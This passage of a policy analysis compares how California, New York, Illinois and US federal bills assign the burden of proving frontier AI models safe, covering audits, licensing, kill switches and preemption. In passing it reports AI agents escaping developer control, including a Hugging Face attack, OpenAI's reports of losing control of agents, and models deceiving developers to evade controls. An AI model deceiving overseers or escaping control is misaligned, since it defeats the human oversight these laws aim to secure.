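People with physical injuries lost relatively little when the proposal was withdrawn, because the product rules give them stronger presumptions. EU equality law also gives the rejected applicant some help. Once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. But she has no similar presumption against the company that made the software, and neither does a business whose systems an AI agent has damaged. Both have to rely on national law, which may require them to prove how the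 developer was at fault.

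## California, New York and Illinois: from proof of safety to disclosure and audit

Starting in 2024, lawmakers in several American states proposed making AI developers show that their products were safe. California, New York and Illinois enacted lighter laws, which require the biggest developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires yearly audits.

A 2024 Hawaii bill that never became law went furthest. It would have created a state office to decide whether companies could offer new AI tools to consumers, and it called for "affirmative proof of safety" from developers. A hostile commentary in Reason, *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, takes this to mean proof that a product will never harm anyone. The passage it quotes doesn't define the proof and mentions a balance with innovation, so the office could have accepted weaker proof.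 But the drafters encouraged the stricter reading by describing the precautionary principle as requiring regulation of substantial possible risks "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". That is close to Sunstein's definition of the version he rejected.

### California's "positive safety determination"

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or expected to perform as well as those models. The April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one.

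A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for what outside experts might get the model to do by modifying it after training.

A developer that could exclude these dangers would make a "positive safety determination" and certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state government. Clymer and colleagues would call this an inability argument. A developer of a weaker model could rely on an earlier determination for a more capable one.

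A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol, and test the model after training. If the tests still left doubt, the developer could release the model with safeguards and without an official's approval, unless an "unreasonable risk" of a disaster remained.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains how the state would have enforced these duties. The new division would review developers' yearly certificates and advise the Attorney General, who could ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted. Courts could grant such an order only after harm had occurred or under an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would have to produce the evidence of safety, but in court the state would normally bear the burden of persuasion.

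Business groups objected strongly. The California Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" (CalChamber, 2024). Its concern about timing was reasonable, because developers would have had to judge a model's abilities before the model existed. Other objections were less accurate. According to Reason magazine, developers could face criminal penalties if someone misused their models, but the April draft punished violations with civil penalties. It did extend the crime of perjury, which concerns false statements by the developer.

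### How the amendments changed the duty

The California Legislature first made the determination optional. Its amended *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced "require" with "authorize" and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The safety duties now applied by default, but a developer could avoid most of them by showing that its model lacked dangerous abilities. The Senate passed this version on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

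A later draft from the California Legislature lowered the standard of proof for the exemption. A developer only had to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability, rather than exclude the possibility. A California Assembly committee then proposed removing the exemption and adding outside audits. Without the exemption, the developer of a large but plainly harmless model would have had to follow the same procedures as everyone else.

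The bill that reached the governor at the end of August held developers to a standard of "reasonable care". Unlike assurance, which concerns the result, this standard concerns the developer's conduct, and a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a court judging whether a developer had been careful could consider the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of its rivals. The comparison with rivals would help little if the whole industry was careless.

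The final bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban also covered internal use, except for training, testing and legal compliance. Before release, developers had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. They also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The Attorney General could seek an injunction against a violation, so the state could have stopped a release by persuading a judge.

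### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), he objected mainly that the bill covered all large models regardless of risk, rather than dangerous models of any size. He also wrote that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Mehta Stein and Harris, 2025, *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*). This put the burden of proof back on those who wanted regulation, even though the companies held much of the evidence and the bill would have made them produce it.

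Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on it. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out developers' duties under the act. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report covering the model's capabilities, the model's limits and the results of the developer's risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services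 a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, usually every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

SB 53 sets no safety standard. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers only have to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. They must follow the framework they publish, so SB 53 prohibits a company from releasing a dangerous model only if the company has promised in its framework to withhold such a model.

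Suppose a developer's tests leave a 0.5% to 5% chance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Under the April 2024 draft, the developer probably could not have made a positive safety determination, so it would have needed safeguards strong enough to remove any unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, it can publish a summary of its assessment and release the model, if its own framework allows the release.

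The maximum penalty also fell. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all its duties.

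SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Newsom had objected to judging models by size. It changed how much developers of models above that threshold had to do. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it formalized what many companies were already doing voluntarily, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). But the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the law would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks", the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports.

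### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to publish a safety protocol and keep records of their tests. The Attorney General could seek an injunction, or penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

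Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban on risky releases and, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The maximum penalties are now $1 million and $3 million. New York is stricter than California in some respects, because developers have only 72 hours to report an incident and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam's summary of the state laws.

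### Audits in Illinois, auditors in California

Illinois restored independent audits, one of the requirements that California had dropped. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the audits begin in 2028, along with duties to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The full audit goes to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and the public gets a redacted summary.

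The audit is useful but limited, because it checks only whether the company has complied with its own framework. If the framework allows a high level of risk, a company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. The EU's procedure for software used in hiring has the same gap and, unlike Illinois's, does not require an outside auditor.

California has taken the opposite route by regulating auditors without requiring audits. Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a public register of AI auditors and bars them from checking their own earlier work or companies in which they have a financial interest. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with state AI law must be registered. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) lets auditors with proven expertise apply for a higher, voluntary status as "independent verification organizations".

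Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that nobody could expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These laws still allow a developer to assess itself. Its main incentive to hire an auditor is legal protection, because SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* expects courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it finds the phrase unclear.

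Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel of experts advising Newsom has suggested letting state officials assign the auditors instead.

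| Text | What the developer must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early draft | exclude hazardous capabilities or add safeguards | Frontier Model Division | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | yes |
| SB 1047, as passed (vetoed) | take reasonable care and publish a protocol | yearly outside auditor | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | yes |
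| SB 53 | publish a framework and follow it | no routine check | $1 million per violation | no |
| RAISE Act, as passed | publish a protocol and add safeguards | Attorney General | $10 million, then $30 million | yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | publish a framework and follow it | new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | no |
| Illinois SB 315 | publish a framework and pass on audit results | yearly outside auditor | civil action by the Attorney General | no |

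### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Officials risk choosing the wrong rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. Scott Singer was also a lead writer of the report on which SB 53 is based, so he was likely to be sympathetic to the law. Even so, the guide treats how detailed the published frameworks should be as an open question. California therefore has no settled standard for telling a good framework from a poor one.

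The state also has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A company can weaken its framework if it discloses major changes within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and SB 53 gave California no power to object.

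The public cannot yet see how well incident reporting works or how many reports developers have filed, because the reports are exempt from public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. In February the office had not released its reporting system and offered only contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

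The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a problem with California's definition of a reportable incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says developers have to report only incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe, which would exclude the attack. But Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists another category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack fits that category. It would have met the definition in SB 1047 much more easily, because that bill covered unrequested autonomous behaviour and failures of control whenever they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

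California's first big case against a frontier developer over such an incident relies on older laws. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to his complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

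Bonta also alleges that the full extent of the danger is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he is right, SB 53 had been in force for almost a year without giving the state the information it most needed. In this case the courts may be able to force changes that SB 53 cannot, but only after the harm has occurred, and the state has to prove its claims.

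### A first step or a replacement?

Supporters present disclosure as a first step, a phrase that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues use. Newsom admitted that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return to California law under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Disclosure could make a stricter law easier to write, because officials need to know which tests exist and what those tests reveal before they can set a standard of proof.

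The later recommendations to Newsom support this reading. In November 2026 the panel proposed that the state set baseline safety standards and that licensed organisations test models throughout development and use. Developers would have to show that they could shut down their models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could then challenge the order in court.

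These proposals would return more of the burden of proof to developers than SB 53 did, but not all of it. Developers would have to show that they met the state's standards, but the state would have to produce the evidence for an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature passes them. Congress could also displace the state laws altogether, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticises a bill that would do so.

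The history of the bills suggests that disclosure has so far been a replacement for stricter rules rather than a first step toward them. In both California and New York, it took the place of a ban on unreasonably risky releases that legislators had already passed. A series of attacks by AI agents revived the stricter ideas, rather than anything companies had published under SB 53. Newsom's order of September 2026 brought back several parts of the bill he had vetoed and cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Disclosure could still become a first step if legislators add a standard that companies do not write themselves and a consequence for failing to meet it.

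Disclosure also informs the public without giving it a say in releases. Californians can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but they cannot sue a developer for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules. They do elect the legislators and the Attorney General, who have pushed for stricter rules, and the governor, who vetoed one such bill. Mehta Stein and Harris pointed out in 2025 that voters could bypass the legislature with a statewide ballot measure, as they had done for privacy.

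## The United States government: voluntary review and the bills for approval before release

No federal law requires an American developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. In 2026 the government relied instead on a voluntary review, on an accord that President Donald Trump signed with six company heads and, once, on export controls. Members of Congress drafted rival bills, some of which would make a developer wait for official approval.

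### Voluntary review and a compulsory halt

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. Bullock describes a marked shift among Trump administration officials after the announcement. For months they had dismissed concerns about AI's security risks and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state laws.

On 2 June Trump issued an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

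Ten days later, on 12 June, the government halted access to two of Anthropic's models using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes.

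Observers disagree about how to describe this practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, whereas Tam describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary. Legally, Tam is right, because under the order's disclaimer a developer could refuse the review and release its model without breaking any rule the order created. In practice, the June halt gave developers a strong reason to cooperate, because officials who disliked a release could use a different law against it. But the halt withdrew models that customers already had, and did not require anyone to seek approval for the next one.

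The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord of 29 September, which was also voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord left room for future regulation but relied mostly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House created a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This set a deadline for one of the accord's promises, but a developer that missed it would apparently not be breaking the law.

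### The FRONTIER Act in July and November

The main House bill began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. They then split up the draft and introduced its rules for the most powerful models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

The bill would require companies that train frontier models to disclose information about the models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The reviewers would be private "independent verification organizations". Under the June draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would certify these organizations, and they would conduct twice-yearly audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Tech Times, *Federal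 AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act also varies its duties by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The News International reports that the bill would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Developers would therefore have to produce evidence, but they could release a model unless the government stopped them.

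In November Trahan published a revised version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement work, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

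The revised bill would still set no binding federal safety standards. A verification organisation could report that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but it would have no federal limit to compare that advice with.

### Bills that put officials between the developer and the user

The SAFE AI Act would set such limits. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Maloy argued that developers should "be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use.

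Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the serious frontier bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This would give outsiders much more power than the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have let in, who can only publish what they find.

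The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The sponsors seem to have had in mind victims like Hugging Face, which the European Union's new product liability rules would not have helped. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

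Emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in February 2027, most of the duties on developers would begin in August 2028.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, which Targeted News Service carried. The bill would create a full licensing system, under which nobody could release an advanced model without approval. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, whereas under SAFE the government would do its own. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves, and that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company.

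Two other bills would require a government test before release. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, and would pay daily fines for violations. The two senators were pressing for a vote in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

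In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Their bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, developers could release the model without the recommendations.

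### Drafts from the Senate leadership, Anthropic and Pramila Jayapal

Three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. In October, Hashim and Irwin thought a deal on the bill still seemed a long way off.

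Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to members of Congress, and Politico published it in October. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review these developers. The developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result.

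Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants Congress to treat AI companies much as it treats national banks. Under her National AI Charter Act, a framework that is not yet a bill, companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority. All would need reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would need separate approval before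 release, and their developers would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities. Executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework does not define "AI company", so a bank or retailer that trained a model for its own use could not tell whether it needed a charter.

### An inconclusive model under each text

Suppose a large developer finishes testing a new model, and the results leave a 0.5% to 5% chance that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a range that outside evaluators can't narrow. Suppose also that every text covers the developer and is fully in effect.

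Under the executive order, the developer may release the model whether or not it offers the government access. Both versions of the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to explain how it manages the risk and to let verification organisations examine its work. The model would still go on sale unless the government found it dangerous, which is hard to establish when the evidence is consistent with both a 0.5% and a 5% risk.

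Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" has 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department. If the evaluator can't tell whether the risk exists, it has no such finding to report. Commerce would then have little evidence to show a judge, and the model would go on sale.

Schiff's and Jayapal's texts reverse the default, so the model stays off the market until the developer persuades the authority to approve it. The developer would fail under the 1% cut-off from the release example, because the range extends to 5%. A regulator that tolerated a 10% chance could approve the same model. Requiring a licence therefore leaves much of the decision to whoever writes the standard.

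The outcome under the SAFE AI Act depends even more on the wording of its standards. CAISI might require developers to show that a model can't give significant help with a biological weapon, and this developer would fail. But if CAISI only required developers to run certain tests and fix any problems found, the developer would pass, because its tests revealed nothing definite. The commerce secretary could still decide that a possible 5% chance was unacceptably dangerous. The emergency power probably would not apply, since the sponsors reserve it for "a serious and immediate danger".

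The Senate draft would allow release by default, but officials might judge the model unsafe on the same doubtful evidence. The company would then have to sue. Under the ordinary rules of American administrative law, a court reviews whether the agency acted lawfully and had reasonable grounds, and does not decide for itself whether the product is dangerous. If those rules applied, a court would tend to uphold the agency's decision when the evidence was inconclusive.

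Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA might recommend stronger filters on questions about biology, and the developer could add them and release the model. If the NSA were still undecided after 60 days, the model could go on sale without the filters, much as a new drug could under the 1938 law once the review deadline passed. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires developers to take part in tests before release, but a model with inconclusive results would still go on sale unless the bill also requires it to pass.

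| Text | Does the model go on sale? | Who must persuade whom | By what standard | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | yes | nobody has to persuade anyone | none, because review is voluntary | up to 30 days of access |
| FRONTIER Act, July | yes | the government must justify a halt | the model is dangerous | no approval to wait for |
| FRONTIER Act, November | yes | the government must justify a block | the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards | no approval to wait for |
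| SAFE AI Act | depends on the standards CAISI writes | the developer must satisfy government evaluators, and the commerce secretary may block | government safety standards, or "unacceptably dangerous" for a block | emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | not without approval | the developer must persuade the regulator | the regulator's conditions for a licence | release waits for approval |
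| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | yes, unless officials judge it unsafe | officials decide, and the developer may then try to persuade a court | "unsafe", with details under negotiation | a blocked developer waits for the court |
| Anthropic's draft | yes | the Commerce Department must persuade a judge | foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | evaluators report within 72 hours, then the judge decides |
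| Jayapal's charter framework | not without approval | the developer must persuade a federal authority | safety demonstrated in government facilities | release waits for approval |
| American AI Security Act | yes, once the developer follows the NSA's advice or the deadline passes | the developer must satisfy the NSA | the NSA's recommendations | 30 days, plus up to 30 more |

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would govern AI systems after release. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered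 to others, so it probably would not have applied to the start of the Hugging Face attack. The bill also covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, which, read literally, would exempt a brand-new model, however capable.

### Anthropic's trigger and the judge

Anthropic's figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage closely match those in California's SB 53. They set a low bar for disclosure in SB 53, where they determine which risks a developer must write about, but a high bar for intervention in the draft, where they determine when the government may act.

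The figures set how severe the harm must be, leaving the words "foreseeable" and "imminent" to cover how likely it is and how soon it would happen. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people and injures nobody else. That is 36 deaths on average, but a judge could not block the model because 40 deaths is below the threshold. Another model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 1,000 deaths on average. A judge might well find that a 1% chance of an attack at some unknown date is not imminent. The far stricter threshold that Buhl and colleagues sketched would almost certainly have ruled out this second model.

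An "imminent" threat is also difficult to prove before anyone has used the model. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 limited court orders in a similar way, but they also gave developers duties that applied before release. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents leading developers have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Commerce could cite those incidents as evidence of what might come next, but it would still have to convince the judge that something much worse was imminent.

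Requiring a judge has advantages. Judges don't work for the president, they hear both sides, and they usually give reasons that a higher court can review. American courts can also grant temporary orders within days when the danger is urgent. A judge is less useful when the experts are unsure, because the government has the burden of proof and therefore loses.

The draft would also bar every other agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. A repeat of the June halt would apparently need a judge's order. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because it lost access to its best models for nearly three weeks. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies"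 that let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" (The Business Times, *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). Bullock wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" and went further than anything other frontier developers had offered, though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Hashim's criticism seems right when the evidence about a model is inconclusive, because the model would fall below the trigger and no other agency would be free to act. When there is clear evidence against a model, the draft might give the government firmer legal ground than export controls, which Congress did not design to judge whether a product is safe for Americans.

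On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of stronger measures, including risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block a model, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also suggested companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Mandatory thresholds would put the burden of proof back on the developer, which the October draft did not do. Amodei still opposed a pause or ban. Representative Greg Casar replied by promoting the bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed to outlaw superintelligence.

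### Federal floors and ceilings

Congress can also change the burden of proof by preempting state laws, which means displacing them with a federal law on the same matter. States may add stricter rules if the federal law is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and a second attempt to block such rules, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times. The Great American AI Act then proposed a narrower ban that would lapse after three years. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would cover state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not those on how people use AI. Trahan's office named two California laws the bill would affect, one of which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

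Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum standards now set by states into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it justified displacing state laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concluded that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it preempts state laws.

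The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would probably allow Illinois, for example, to have its auditors check models against a state safety limit as well as the company's own framework. The July bill would probably have prevented this.

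SAFE would also set a minimum that states could exceed, and Hashim and colleagues report that MONITOR would leave stronger state laws in place too. The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the dispute is partly over whether its own draft is strong enough to count as one.

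Companies fairly complain that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and a single national standard would let them prepare one safety case. Preemption is easier to defend when the federal law requires at least as much of developers as the state laws it replaces. A federal law that required only disclosure and audits, and barred states from requiring more, would also rule out the stricter, untried standards that California's advisers proposed in November.

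### Arguments for and against licensing

Supporters of a licence can point out that under most of the other texts in the table, a developer whose tests are inconclusive may go ahead, so it has little reason to pay for better ones. A developer that needs approval has to resolve the doubt or lose the sale, and that pressure was the most useful effect of the 1962 drug law. Gottheimer also argued that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. A tester without access to classified information about past weapons programmes might not recognise that a model's answer is dangerous.

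Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups made a related case in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Carson's organisation, ARI (2026). They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, and they wanted independent evaluators to examine models before internal use as well as before release. They argued that companies cannot be trusted to set the rules for their own products. That supports mandatory standards, but Congress could enforce them with fines and blocking orders, as SAFE would, without requiring a licence for every model.

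One objection is that big companies could use licensing to protect themselves from competitors. If a review cost a developer $20 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on the review, but a company with $200 million would spend 10%. OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its motive could have been sincere concern, a wish to keep rivals out, or both.

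Congress can reduce the problem by exempting small companies, as Anthropic's framework does with its revenue and spending thresholds. But a small company might find a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model, which would then be exempt. The exemption also doesn't address a subtler kind of capture, in which the regulated companies write the standard because nobody else knows enough to do so. Anthropic's draft is an early example of a developer proposing the legal test for its own products.

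The government may also lack the staff to do the job. The House Republicans' summer bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Lieu's bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, so the centre's annual budget would be less than the computing cost of training any one of them.

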